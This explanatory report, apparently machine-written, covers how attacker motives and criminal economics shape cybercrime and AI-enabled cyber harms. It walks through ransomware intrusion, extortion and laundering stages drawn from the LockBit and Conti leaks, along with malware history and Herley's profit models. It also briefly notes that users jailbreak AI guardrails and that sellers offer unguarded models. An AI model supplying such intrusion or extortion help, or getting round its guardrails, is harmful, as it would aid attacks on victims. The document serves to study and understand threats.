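# How attacker motives and criminal economics shape which AI-enabled cyber harms occur

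## Attackers, their motives and how an intrusion pays

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, spy on or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. People attack computers for money, for political causes, for governments and sometimes for fun, and some of them now use artificial intelligence to do it. Much of the worry about this is over what an attacker could do with an AI system that writes code and finds software flaws. Other researchers start with the attackers and study what they want, what an attack costs them and how they benefit from it.

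Motives matter because many attacks that would work never happen. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a technical report from Microsoft Research, describes an "enormous gap between potential and actual harm". For example, some people use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than a thief could gain from them. Attackers also leave most software flaws alone, as *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* notes. There are also too few criminals to target everyone. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that in a population of two billion internet users, even two million attackers would face a thousand users each.

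AI risk is hard to judge because an attack can be rare for two different reasons: hardly anyone has the skill, or plenty of people have it but none of them gains enough to bother. An AI system that supplies skill removes only the first obstacle, unless it also makes the attack cheaper or more profitable. For example, software that cheaply reads public social media posts might make it worth collecting dogs' names to get into people's accounts, though the thief would still have to get the money out. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international expert assessment, says that AI systems can write harmful code and find exploitable flaws, and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack takes. Which attacks those tools make common depends a good deal on what their users want.

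### Four motives

Government agencies often sort attackers by motive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) lists six types, including terrorists and disgruntled insiders, but four motives account for nearly all attackers: profit, ideology, state aims and status.

Profit-driven attackers drop methods that don't make money. Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, two Americans who worked in the cybersecurity industry, are a clear example of profit-driven attackers. With a third man, they attacked several US organisations in 2023 and extorted about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one of them. A court sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years in prison each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

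Ideological attackers, usually hacktivists, act for a political, religious or social cause. The pro-Russian network NoName057(16), for example, targets governments and companies with distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. Its followers do not necessarily have technical skills, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the yearly survey of online crime by Europol, the EU police agency.

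State attackers are government services, or groups working for them, that try to gather intelligence, cause disruption or sometimes raise revenue. In 2021, a group associated with the Iranian government was using flaws in Fortinet and Microsoft Exchange products to get into networks ahead of later operations, according to an alert in *Official Alerts & Statements*, a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

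Status-seeking attackers want reputation, amusement or proof that they can get in. Herley describes someone who gets hold of a celebrity's password or a company's web server, posts a few screenshots or defaces the page, and goes no further. The break-in is this attacker's goal, whereas a profit-driven attacker still has to turn the access into money.

Real people and groups do not keep to one of these categories. That Iranian group later used ransomware, a criminal's tool. Qilin, a leading extortion gang of 2025, presents itself as ideologically motivated, but Europol judges that its motive is money. States also hire or pressure criminals, some of whom do not know whom they are serving, while others cooperate under coercion or in return for protection from prosecution. Europol describes such state-linked actors as "customers among other customers" in the market for criminal services. The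 technique also reveals little about the attacker, since extortionists use DDoS attacks to pressure victims and criminals use them against rivals. Asking what a particular attack was for is usually more informative than asking what sort of person carried it out.

### An extortion attack from start to finish

Malware is software built to get into or damage a computer system. Ransomware is malware that locks data so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking it. Gangs often steal a copy of the data first and threaten to publish it. This is called data extortion, and it works whether or not they also lock the data.

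Much of what outsiders know about the daily routine of the ransomware business comes from data stolen from LockBit, one of the most prolific groups. In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit and published the database behind its management panel, with records from December 2024 to April 2025. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) analysed the database's negotiation chats and traced the payments.

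Criminals can buy or rent tools, access and labour through crime-as-a-service, so they need not master every step of an attack. LockBit's developers, for example, write the ransomware and run the website where victims negotiate. They mostly leave the break-ins to affiliates, attackers who use a group's software and brand in return for a share of the ransom. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) lists other sellers who offer stolen data, break-ins to order, and hosting and proxy services that cater to criminals. Signing up can be cheap. LockBit charged $777 for its lower-tier programme, and its panel labelled 62 of its 75 users "newbie".

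#### Getting in

The affiliate first needs a way into a company's network, and the simplest is a working password. The affiliate can get one through a phishing email, which tricks an employee into giving it away, or through an infostealer, which is malware that collects saved logins from infected computers. The affiliate can also buy access from a broker, who breaks into networks and sells the entry to others. Aleksei Volkov did this for several ransomware groups, and a US court sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that he charged up to $1,000 for access to a business network, plus a percentage of the profits. Some gangs recruit people to break in. CISA (2026) warns that Gunra, a newer group, offers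 a share of the ransom to penetration testers, whose legal work is breaking into systems with the owner's consent.

Software flaws are the other main way in. Attackers most prize the zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed when an attacker first uses it. An ordinary extortion attack doesn't need one, because a flaw with a published fix gives the same access if the victim never installed the fix.

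#### Moving through the network

One employee's login rarely gives access to anything worth a ransom, so the affiliate has to use it to get further into the network. In a typical LockBit attack, as Castaño and colleagues reconstruct it, the intruder installs remote-control software, then extracts more passwords from the computer's memory until some of them carry administrator rights. With those rights, the intruder changes central settings across the network to switch off the antivirus program, delete activity logs and erase the copies that Windows keeps for recovering files. The intruder then surveys the network's files and machines and spreads from one machine to the next. The affiliate does all this work without knowing whether it will earn anything. A broker who sold the access for a flat fee has already been paid, while the affiliate has earned nothing so far and may have spent a little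 money.

#### Copying and locking

Next the affiliate uploads selected files to cloud storage. This theft has become a more important part of the threat than the encryption that follows. Europol observes that companies now cope better with losing data than with seeing it published, and that many are more willing to pay to keep stolen files private than to recover encrypted ones. The affiliate then runs the developers' program, which encrypts every file it can reach, scrambling them so that nobody can read them without a key. The program also leaves a ransom note and changes the desktop wallpaper. Victims with working backups could restore their files without the key, so attackers look for the backups. In one case CISA describes, Gunra's attackers deleted the backups at both the victim's main data centre and its disaster recovery centre.

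#### Negotiating

The ransom note directs the victim to a chat page on Tor, a network that hides where a site is hosted. Gunra gives its victims five to seven days before it publishes their data. The LockBit chats feel routine. The attacker states a demand, offers to unlock a few files free as proof, haggles, threatens to leak or destroy the data, takes payment and explains how to run the unlocking tool, which did not always work.

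Affiliates also use victims' financial documents to argue that they can pay. Castaño and colleagues found that affiliates had on several occasions referred a victim to its own insurance contract, which they had stolen, and said the policy would cover the sum. Another affiliate cited the balance on the victim's bank statements. Attackers can also buy this kind of analysis. DragonForce, a rival group, sells analysis of stolen data together with call scripts and draft letters, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom, according to Europol. Victims of one group Volkov supplied also reported harassing phone calls and DDoS attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison*.

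Victims often bring in professional negotiators, who can abuse their position. Angelo Martino, the third man in the Goldberg and Martin case, negotiated for ransomware victims and passed their confidential information to attackers to drive up the ransom.

Even ransomware gangs do not choose their victims by money alone. When a Russian organisation and a Russian-speaking victim appeared in the LockBit chats, the affiliates referred both to the gang's boss, who offered free unlocking tools and blamed an infiltrator. LockBit's later software checks a computer's location to avoid Russian-language systems. Fear of the local police would explain this avoidance of Russian targets at least as well as patriotism.

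#### Collecting and laundering the money

Monetization is the set of steps that turn access or stolen data into money the attacker can spend. A ransom in Bitcoin is not quite spendable yet, because anyone can follow the payments on Bitcoin's public ledger. Castaño and colleagues traced 19 payment addresses this way. At 16 of them, 19 to 20% of the money went to an address that the gang's administrators held, and the rest moved on, presumably to the affiliate. Goldberg, Martin and Martino had agreed to the same split with the administrators of BlackCat, the ransomware they used. On a ransom of $1.2 million, that gives the administrators about $240,000 and the three men about $960,000, or $320,000 each if they split it evenly.

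Specialists also hide the money trail. *Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence by Network Forensic Analysis* (2026) lists payment processors among the standard players in the ransomware trade. They move funds through cryptocurrency exchanges or through money mules, who receive money and pass it on. Mixing services pool many users' coins so that deposits are hard to match with withdrawals. Cryptomixer, which Swiss and German police shut down in November 2025, had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016, according to Europol. To make payments harder to trace, some LockBit affiliates offered victims a discount of around 20% for paying in the cryptocurrency Monero.

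A single attack may involve a broker, an affiliate, a team of developers and a launderer, and it fails if any essential job goes undone. At any given time, one input is usually scarcer than the rest, such as skilled intruders, victims who pay, or safe ways to cash out. That input is the binding constraint, so more of anything else does little to raise the number of attacks.

### AI tools and the scenarios people worry about

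A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text, including working computer code, in response to instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step until it reaches a goal or gives up. In the attack above, a language model could write the phishing email or summarise the stolen insurance policy. An agent could in principle try passwords and map the network, which is the slow middle part of the attack.

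AI companies use guardrails, such as training, filters and account monitoring, to try to stop their models from helping with harm. Users sometimes use prompts to get around these guardrails, which is called jailbreaking, and dark web sellers offer models without them. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's speed, scale or success due to AI. A large uplift at one step can mean a small uplift for the whole attack if the binding constraint is elsewhere.

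The possible misuses of AI are better judged separately, because they attract different people and leave the attacker with different work to do after the technical part succeeds. Public discussion tends to group them together.

- Scams. AI writes the messages, imitates a voice or keeps up the conversation that persuades someone to hand over money. One common form is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or a trusted partner and asks staff to transfer funds. The motive is profit, and the victim sends the money personally.
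- Extortion. This is the attack described above, with AI doing some or all of the steps. Somebody at the victim's end still has to decide to pay.
- Mass exploitation of flaws. AI finds a software flaw, or writes the code that takes advantage of one, and the attacker hits as many systems as possible before their owners install a fix. A thief and a spy could both use this, but a thief then has thousands of break-ins to turn into money.
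- Espionage. A state attacker, usually, gets in, reads and copies, and hopes that nobody ever notices. No one has to pay, and the value lies in the information.
- Political leaks. The attacker steals documents and publishes them to embarrass a government, a party or a company. Ideological and state attackers both have reason to do it, and publication is the end of the job.
- Sabotage of infrastructure. The target is electricity, water, transport or health care. State attackers sometimes plant themselves in such systems long before they mean to use the access, and Europol reports that NoName057(16) appears to be exploring attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery.
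- Self-spreading destructive malware. A program copies itself from machine to machine and wipes or locks what it finds, with nobody steering. Whoever releases it gives up most of the control over whom it hits, friends and paying customers included.

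## How malware moved from a hobby to an industry

People wrote self-spreading programs for about twenty years before many of them made money from it. Some of these programs spread around the world in a day, so a lack of technical skill can't explain the delay. When an obstacle disappeared during this history, attackers sometimes changed what they did, but at other times hardly anything happened.

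### Viruses written for fun

In 1982, Rich Skrenta, a 15-year-old schoolboy in Pennsylvania, wrote Elk Cloner, a virus (a program that copies itself onto other disks or into other programs). It spread between Apple II home computers on floppy disks and occasionally displayed a short poem. Two brothers in Lahore created Brain, the first widespread virus for IBM-compatible PCs, in 1986. They put their names, address and phone numbers in the code, which suggests they didn't expect trouble with the police. Festering Hate, from 1988, spread with pirated Apple II software and destroyed every file it could reach once it found nothing more to infect. Its creators signed it with pseudonyms, displayed what was apparently an FBI informant's home phone number, and in the last version mocked a programmer who sold antivirus software. It's hard to see how any of this could have earned them money.

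The best evidence on why people wrote viruses comes from Sarah Gordon's 1994 study, *The Generic Virus Writer*. She sent a questionnaire to 47 virus writers and got 18 back. Another 43 people from the scene talked to her without filling it in, and three sent hostile replies. She described four people at length: a 16-year-old at school, an 18-year-old student, an adult with a job, and a student who had quit writing viruses. None of the four said he wrote viruses for money. The 16-year-old felt "almost sorry" for the people whose machines he infected. Hardly anyone had a target in mind, apart from the makers of antivirus products. The student who had quit called virus writing a hobby and said his output had been "directly proportional to my level of boredom". He stopped because he was busy and viruses no longer interested him much. Gordon could not check who had written what, and friendlier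 virus writers were probably more likely to respond, but the answers are consistent with the viruses themselves.

Gordon (1999) returned to the subject five years later in *Throwback Thursday* and found that little had changed. The motives she listed included curiosity, politics, love (the Ivana virus tells Ivana that its author loves her) and groups marking their turf. Some people wrote a virus with a particular function because an antivirus researcher had called them too stupid to do it. Most writers grew out of the hobby, and new teenagers took their places. Fear of the law did little to stop them. Attention was much of the reward, but according to Symantec's *A Personal Perspective*, an account from inside the scene, it also brought these writers visits from the federal authorities.

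Email gave them a far larger audience. Melissa, in March 1999, arrived as a Word document and sent itself to the first 50 addresses in the victim's address book. ILOVEYOU, in May 2000, posed as a love letter, mailed itself to the whole address book and overwrote files. Sasser, in 2004, didn't need anybody to open anything, because it got in through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed less than three weeks earlier. Its author was a German teenager. (Self-spreading malware came back in 2017 with WannaCry and NotPetya, but Western governments blame state attackers for both.)

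Worms like these solved the problem of spreading malware widely. Onel de Guzman, the Manila student behind ILOVEYOU, even turned out to have a kind of safe haven, since the Philippines had no law against what he had done and prosecutors dropped the case. His program could reach millions of computers, and by his own account he wanted passwords from them so that he could get online without paying.

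### A ransom demand in 1989

Joseph Popp, an evolutionary biologist, had tried to make victims pay in 1989, ten years before Melissa. He posted floppy disks, presented as information about AIDS, to the people on a mailing list. The program on them counted how many times the computer started up. At the ninetieth start, it hid the directories, scrambled the file names on the hard drive and displayed a demand that the user renew the software licence by sending $189 to a post office box in Panama. This was the first known ransomware, but it was not a viable business.

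Part of the trouble was technical. Popp's program left the contents of the files alone, and anyone who took it apart could work out how to reverse the scrambling, so victims soon had free repair tools. In 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung published a way for attackers to prevent this. Their malware locks the victim's files with a random key, then locks that key with a public key. Only the attacker holds the private key that undoes this, so taking the program apart doesn't help the victim. Criminals were using this sort of encryption by 2006, in a program called Gpcode. File-locking ransomware still did not become a major trade until late 2013, so encryption can't have been what held it back for most of that time.

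Popp's other problems were about money. He had to buy a disk and a stamp for every potential victim, whether or not that person paid him. Victims had to get $189 to Panama and trust a stranger to send a fix. Somebody then had to collect the post from an address that appeared on every demand. Police arrested Popp, and a court found him unfit to stand trial. He said the money was for AIDS research, so his motive is uncertain. A modern AI model could have written him much better encryption, but he would still have had to collect payments by post.

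### Spam and stolen bank passwords

Moore, Clayton and Anderson write in *The Economics of Online Crime* (2009) that online crime became a serious industry in about 2004, and that much of the nuisance before then came from amateurs seeking bragging rights.

Infected computers now had buyers, though the techniques for infecting them had not changed much. Email providers were blocking the servers that spammers used, so spammers wanted thousands of ordinary home machines to send from. The Sobig worms of 2003 turned infected PCs into spam relays. A botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers under one person's control, could send spam one day and knock websites offline the next, and its owner could rent it out for either purpose. A worm's author no longer needed a scheme for making money from infected computers, because other people already had one. Online pharmacies also paid spammers commission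 on sales through affiliate programmes, an arrangement that ransomware developers later used.

Zeus, which appeared in 2007, stole the passwords people typed into their banks' websites. Somebody still had to move the money out of the victim's account and turn it into cash without being identified, and specialists took on that work. Moore and colleagues describe people who collect card numbers, PINs and passwords and sell them to brokers, who sell them to "cashiers", who steal and launder the money. They compare the trade to Adam Smith's pin factory, where output rises greatly because each worker does one small task. Since no one in the chain needed every skill, labour limited the trade less than before.

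In 2011 somebody leaked the source code of Zeus, which gave criminals a powerful tool for free, but many of them couldn't get it to work. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, note that a profitable trade grew up in configuring and maintaining it for them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, describe the next step, when sellers of hard-to-use tools found that they earned more by renting out the results of the tool and the help together. Customers of such a service need almost no skill. Other criminals therefore removed the skill constraint for a fee, which the leak alone had not done. A chatbot that talks a beginner through a configuration file would be competing with people who already sell that help.

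### Ransoms in Bitcoin

Extortionists still needed a good way to get paid, and by 2010 a Russian gang had found one in premium-rate text messages. Its malware, WinLock, filled the victim's screen with pornography until they sent a text costing around $10, but it didn't encrypt anything. Russian police arrested nine people over the scheme, which reportedly made more than $16 million, or roughly 1.6 million text messages. Very crude malware could earn a lot if victims found it easy to pay. But text messages were impractical for collecting large ransoms, and every payment had to go through a phone company.

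With Bitcoin, an attacker could demand any sum from anyone in the world, and no bank or phone company could block or reverse the payment. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, combined Bitcoin payments with strong encryption and was delivered to victims by a botnet built on Zeus. One estimate, based on Bitcoin transactions, is that its operators took in about $27 million in two months. Another is that they made about $3 million before the authorities shut it down. These figures are hard to reconcile, though the higher one may include money that wasn't ransom. Either sum was enough to attract imitators within months.

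CryptoLocker also took prepaid vouchers, so it doesn't prove that ransomware needed Bitcoin. Bitcoin's advantage grew later, when gangs turned from home users to companies and demanded ransoms too large for voucher schemes to handle. The security news site Krebs on Security (2021) reported that in January 2021 the ransomware group DarkSide demanded $30 million from a company with $15 billion in annual revenue, and the company bargained the demand down to $11 million.

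Victims needed an easy way to buy Bitcoin too, and legal businesses supplied it. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) traced ransoms that victims paid to the gang Conti and its predecessor Ryuk. Over 90% of the money they could identify came from either Gemini, a regulated US exchange, or an unidentified cluster of addresses that may belong to a trading desk or to a firm that negotiates for victims.

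The criminals invented very little of this. Academics published the encryption method, and Bitcoin also came from outside cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is normal for the cybercrime underground, which has no research budget and seldom produces new technology, but is good at adapting other people's technology and finding business models for it.

### Affiliates, brokers and leak sites

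In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercrimes as start-ups that must overcome barriers to entry and then face a different limit on growth. Ransomware fits this pattern well. Once victims could pay large sums, the number of companies a gang could break into limited its growth.

Developers eased that shortage of labour by recruiting affiliates, starting in about 2015. GandCrab relied on affiliates until 2019, when it claimed to have extorted more than $2 billion and closed. Many researchers think the same operation continued under a new name, REvil. These programmes competed for talent. DarkSide, which appeared in August 2020, vetted applicants and promised skilled intruders a large share of the proceeds and help with networks they could not manage alone.

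Attackers often got into those networks through the older banking malware. Gray and colleagues trace how members of the crew behind Dyre, a program for stealing bank logins, moved to a successor called Trickbot after the authorities shut Dyre down in 2015. Trickbot infections then became the way in for Ryuk, and later for Conti. An infected office computer had been worth what a thief could take from the bank accounts its users logged in to, but now it could give access to a company that might pay millions. Krebs on Security (2022) cites an FBI figure of more than $61 million for Ryuk's first year. This is one of the clearest cases of profit-driven attackers keeping their skills and changing their method when another one paid better. Gangs without a botnet could buy access from brokers, so they no longer had to find their own way into networks.

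Gangs next began stealing files as well as encrypting them, which let them extort even companies that had good backups. In 2019 one gang opened the first public leak site, where it could post the files of victims who refused to pay, and Gray and colleagues count about 80 groups that have opened one since. DarkSide demanded separate payments for the decryption key and for a promise to destroy the stolen data. It later let affiliates order phone calls and DDoS attacks against a victim from the same control panel. It also offered to warn stock traders before it published a listed company's files, so that they could bet on the share price falling.

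The remaining constraint, fear of arrest, is the hardest to put a date on, because nobody can point to the year when Russia became safe for cybercriminals. Lusthaus (2025) counts protectors among the people who make up the cybercrime industry, alongside coders, managers and street criminals. According to Check Point Research, Conti advertised for staff on ordinary Russian job sites and had physical offices, which would have been reckless if the local police had been looking for it. But freedom from prosecution does not seem to be enough to create an industry, since de Guzman could not be prosecuted and did not start one in Manila.

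### Wages and boredom at Conti

Outsiders know a great deal about the Conti gang because its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to a leak of its internal chats. The gang pledged that support on 25 February 2022, and two days later someone, probably a Ukrainian researcher, published the chats, according to the threat intelligence firm KELA (2022). Gray and colleagues analysed more than 168,000 of the messages and traced the Bitcoin addresses in them.

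Conti put many of its people on a salary. A manager called Mango gave his boss, Stern, a budget for five teams:

| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence gathering | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |

That works out to about $1,800 per person, which fits the $1,000 to $2,000 a month that Krebs on Security reports for most employees. Mango said that some coders earned $5,000 to $10,000. Senior people made far more, and Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to one manager, who went by Tramp. Staff were paid on the 1st and the 15th. They worked five-day weeks, in shifts, so that somebody was always on duty if a server failed or a victim wanted to talk.

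Salaries were by far Conti's largest cost, making up at least $21.9 million of the $31.2 million in expenses that Gray and colleagues identified. Its profit is harder to estimate. They count $77.9 million in income, more than double the expenses, but affiliates took most of many ransoms. At a 20% share, the most common in their data, Conti's own cut would be about $15.6 million, which would not cover the wages. Either the gang kept much more than that or the list of ransoms is far from complete. Gray and colleagues say the list is probably incomplete, and cite another estimate of $180 million for 2021 alone.

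Conti was also often short of cash. In March 2021 an employee reported that the fund for servers and subscriptions was $1,240 short. Another time, the gang forgot to pay for a web domain and probably lost the infected computers that depended on it. In February 2022 the boss went into hiding, and staff learned that there was not enough money for everyone's wages and that they should take two or three months off, according to The Intercept (2022). To get cash out, members had to travel from city to city to use different banks, according to Dark Reading's *What the Conti Ransomware Group Data Leak Tells Us*. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, likens running a malware gang to running a tech start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang cannot raise money from investors as a legal start-up can, so it has to fund everything from its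 profits.

Much of the work at Conti was dull. Microsoft updated the antivirus program built into Windows about every four hours, and each time somebody had to check that it still didn't detect Conti's malware. "Our work is generally not difficult, but monotonous", a manager called Bentley told a new tester. Employees complained of days without sleep, and many left. Mango admitted that people on the crime forums were accusing Conti of recruiting "galley slaves". Some recruits didn't know what Conti did, and wondered why their employer paid them in cryptocurrency and wouldn't tell them its name.

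Collier and colleagues found the same tedium at the cheap end of the market. They interviewed people who ran booters, services that carry out DDoS attacks for paying customers, and searched an archive of 25 cybercrime forums. Running a booter mostly means keeping servers up, placating customers and replacing accounts that PayPal or a hosting company has closed. The job suits some people at first, and one operator liked being able to sit in his chair, smoke weed and still make money. But other hackers admire technical skill and have little respect for this work, and operators burn out. One said that after almost a year he "lost all motivation" and left. The interviews were few and covered only English-language services. Collier and colleagues warn that established crime groups may be different, though the Conti chats suggest that work in those groups is tedious too.

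This drudgery is one place where AI could plausibly matter. Operators mostly hadn't automated their chores because they didn't know how, and Hughes and colleagues name automating boring logistical work, such as administration, cashing out and managing customers, as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Software that took over Conti's four-hourly tests would have saved wages and replaced people who kept quitting, but it would have helped much less with the trips to the bank.

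### DarkSide and the pipeline

Profit-driven attackers gain nothing from a government's attention, so they can be expected to avoid targets that attract it. An attack on Colonial Pipeline with DarkSide's ransomware in May 2021 tested that expectation. The company took systems offline to contain the attack, shutting down about 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for six days. Parts of the United States ran short of petrol, and prices jumped.

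DarkSide's public statement about the Colonial Pipeline attack was close to an apology. "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society", it wrote, and it promised to check every company its partners wanted to encrypt. Fortune (2021) read this as a hint that an affiliate had carried out the attack. According to Insurance Journal's *Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attackers Say They Seek Cash, Not Chaos* (2021), experts took the statement as a sign that the scheme had gone awry. DarkSide already told affiliates to leave hospitals, schools, charities and funeral homes alone, but it evidently did not stop this attack.

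Despite the apology, within days President Biden threatened to go after the gang, and DarkSide said that it had lost its servers and that someone had emptied the account it used to pay affiliates, as The Record's *Darkside ransomware gang says it lost control of its servers & money* reported. It then announced that it was closing. REvil banned attacks on health care, education and government bodies, according to Krebs on Security (2021), and XSS, a popular Russian-language crime forum, banned threads about ransomware programmes. "There's too much publicity", its administrator explained. Colonial had paid 75 bitcoins, according to iTnews' *DarkSide ransomware crims quit as Colonial Pipeline attack backfires*, so the attack had succeeded by an affiliate's ordinary standards, but it still brought the DarkSide brand to an end.

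Attention clearly hurts these criminals, but it is less clear that they gave much up. Outsiders could not tell at the time whether the authorities had taken DarkSide's money or the group had moved it to avoid paying its affiliates. Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* mentions the second possibility. In October, *DarkSide ransomware gang moves some of its Bitcoin after REvil got hit* (Dissent, 2021) passed on a report that the operators of DarkSide and of a newer strain, BlackMatter, had just moved about $6.8 million in Bitcoin, which looks very much like one group using two names. REvil's change in conduct did not keep it out of the news either. In July its ransomware hit customers of Kaseya, a company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. Lusthaus groups that attack with the one on Colonial as attacks that held the attention of governments at the highest level.

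DarkSide sought publicity when it helped the business. It recruited affiliates by advertising that its leak site had steady visits and media coverage, since victims who expect press coverage have more reason to pay. It wanted to avoid only the kind of publicity that leads a president to make threats.

### Hospitals

Many ransomware groups say they leave hospitals alone, but their record of doing so is poor. Ryuk heavily targeted hospital systems during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, thought the likely reason was that hospitals could not tolerate being offline. Because an outage can harm patients, a hospital is likely to pay.

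In Conti's internal chats, someone who was probably an affiliate wanted to extort a sports treatment centre, arguing that it had no resuscitation unit. One of the group's main developers told him that Conti's policy forbade ransoming health care and that he should avoid such targets. But on 14 May 2021, the day Krebs on Security reported DarkSide's closure and REvil's new rules, Conti attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health service. Hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments. About a week later, Conti gave the service a free unlocking tool but still threatened to publish the data it had stolen. The service needed until 21 September to restore all its systems, at an estimated cost of more than $600 million.

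The restraint is so weak partly because affiliates often choose the victims. Operators could lose their brand if an attack causes an outcry, but affiliates can join another programme, and operators can easily take a new name. Conti also seems to have felt safe enough to tolerate a lot of anger, since one member mentioned a team that attacked only defence and military companies. Profit-driven attackers will do severe harm for an ordinary ransom when they expect little trouble for themselves. They can also do it by accident. Analysts at the intelligence firm Flashpoint judged that the people who attacked Colonial had picked a company that could afford to pay and had not meant to damage national infrastructure.

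### One sequence, many causes

It is hard to tell how much buyers for infected machines, specialised labour, Bitcoin, affiliates and leak sites each contributed to malware's growth into an industry, because this history happened only once and much else was changing. While Bitcoin was spreading, companies also came to depend on their networks for nearly everything, Tor gave gangs somewhere to host their sites, and Microsoft made Windows much harder for simple worms to infect. Any of these changes could explain some of the growth in ransomware or the decline of the hobbyist worm. WinLock's $16 million suggests that criminals would have found a way to make money from extortion without Bitcoin, at least through small ransoms, but nobody knows how large the business would have grown.

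The shift from hobby to industry may have come more from new people entering than from existing virus writers changing their motives. Gordon expected most of the virus writers she studied to grow up and stop, and she knew of some who had gone into ordinary computing jobs. The industry that followed could have drawn on people who would never have written a virus for fun. If so, its rise is weak evidence about whether easier money turns a status-seeking attacker into an extortionist. The Dyre and Trickbot crew are better evidence that attackers change their methods, but they started out as thieves rather than status-seekers.

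The surviving records also come mostly from gangs that were hacked, had members arrested, or had their files leaked. Conti's chats were leaked because the gang publicly backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A gang that stayed out of politics and guarded its records better could be operating now with a tenth of Conti's staff, and outsiders would have no payroll records to show it.

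## Economic models of which attacks are worth carrying out

Criminal gangs have to cover their costs, so researchers can reason about their choices even when their records never leak. Several researchers have modeled when an attack is profitable and which attacks criminals will therefore avoid. These models predate AI agents, but each includes a cost or an obstacle that AI could reduce.

### The profit condition

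A profit-driven attacker gains on average if

p × R − c > 0

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, R is the money the attacker has left after laundering it, and c is the cost of one attempt. Herley uses a simpler form of the same condition, average gain minus cost. (He counts the trouble of getting the money out as a cost, whereas here it comes off R.) The average has to include the failures. An $11 million ransom reveals little about whether ransomware pays until someone counts the attacks that earned nothing.

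The cost of an attack includes finding a suitable victim, breaking in, and the expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how bad that would be. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of prison, and the attacker would pay $500,000 to stay out, the expected punishment adds $500 to the cost of each attempt. AI could do much of the labour for less, but it wouldn't reduce the expected punishment unless it also made attackers harder to catch.

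Williams writes in *Acting in Self-Defense*, an opinion piece, that AI has "lowered the cost of sophisticated attacks to almost nothing". He attributes the success of ransomware to start-up costs that are often under $500 and returns that can reach eight figures. Whether an attack is profitable also depends on p, the probability of success, which those figures don't include. If one attempt in 100,000 brings in $10 million, an attempt is worth $100 on average. Herley also argues against treating attacks as free. If they were, criminals would attack every target all the time and use up each profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared, and spam would drown out all other internet traffic.

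R is often much smaller than the value of what the attacker can reach. Herley's main example is the theft of bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud, so the thief needs a money mule to send the money on by an irreversible method. A mule can handle one or two transfers before the transfers start to bounce. Thieves could steal passwords in bulk but couldn't recruit enough mules to use them all, and stolen passwords reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Infected computers were also cheap, at about $100 to $180 per thousand in developed countries.

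### Attacks on a crowd

To make money from a large population, an attacker needs either a method that costs little more for a million people than for a thousand, or a good way of picking victims. Herley calls the first kind of method scalable. Phishing emails and worms are scalable, but most attacks aren't, because they take work for each victim, such as researching an executive before writing a tailored email or keeping up a conversation with someone who has answered a scam. The drawback of scalable methods is that a message that reaches millions of people also reaches security companies, which block it, and other criminals, who copy it.

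If an AI agent could do the work for each victim cheaply, some non-scalable attacks would behave more like scalable ones. This is probably the most direct way AI bears on Herley's argument, since he treats cost as what mainly limits attackers.

The difference between attacking one person and attacking a crowd also explains why so many careless people come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, says that a person facing a determined enemy has a weakest-link defence, because the enemy tries everything and gets in through whatever that person neglected. A mass attacker uses one method on everybody, so the attacker's income depends on the combined precautions of the whole crowd, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-effort defence. If only a few people use their dog's name as a password, a mass attacker would lose money searching for them, so everyone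 else's precautions protect them too.

Florêncio and Herley assume that the attacker goes after many people at once, spends something on each and must profit on average. They predict that many attacks will never happen even though plenty of individual victims would be worth attacking. The prediction doesn't apply to someone whom an attacker has singled out, such as a politician or a former partner.

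### Why scammers write implausible emails

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines the problem of picking victims. The scammer offers a stranger a share of a fortune, and the victim ends up sending the scammer money. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and 34% named another West African country. Nigeria seems a terrible choice because it is so well known for this scam. The scammers invent other details of their stories, so they could easily have named a different country, such as Switzerland.

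Herley's explanation is that sending the emails costs almost nothing but answering the replies costs a lot. Each reply starts a long correspondence, which earns money only if the person eventually pays. The scammer loses money on people who play along for a while and then get suspicious. A ridiculous email puts most of them off at the start. A more believable one would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the wasted correspondence would cost more than the extra victims would pay.

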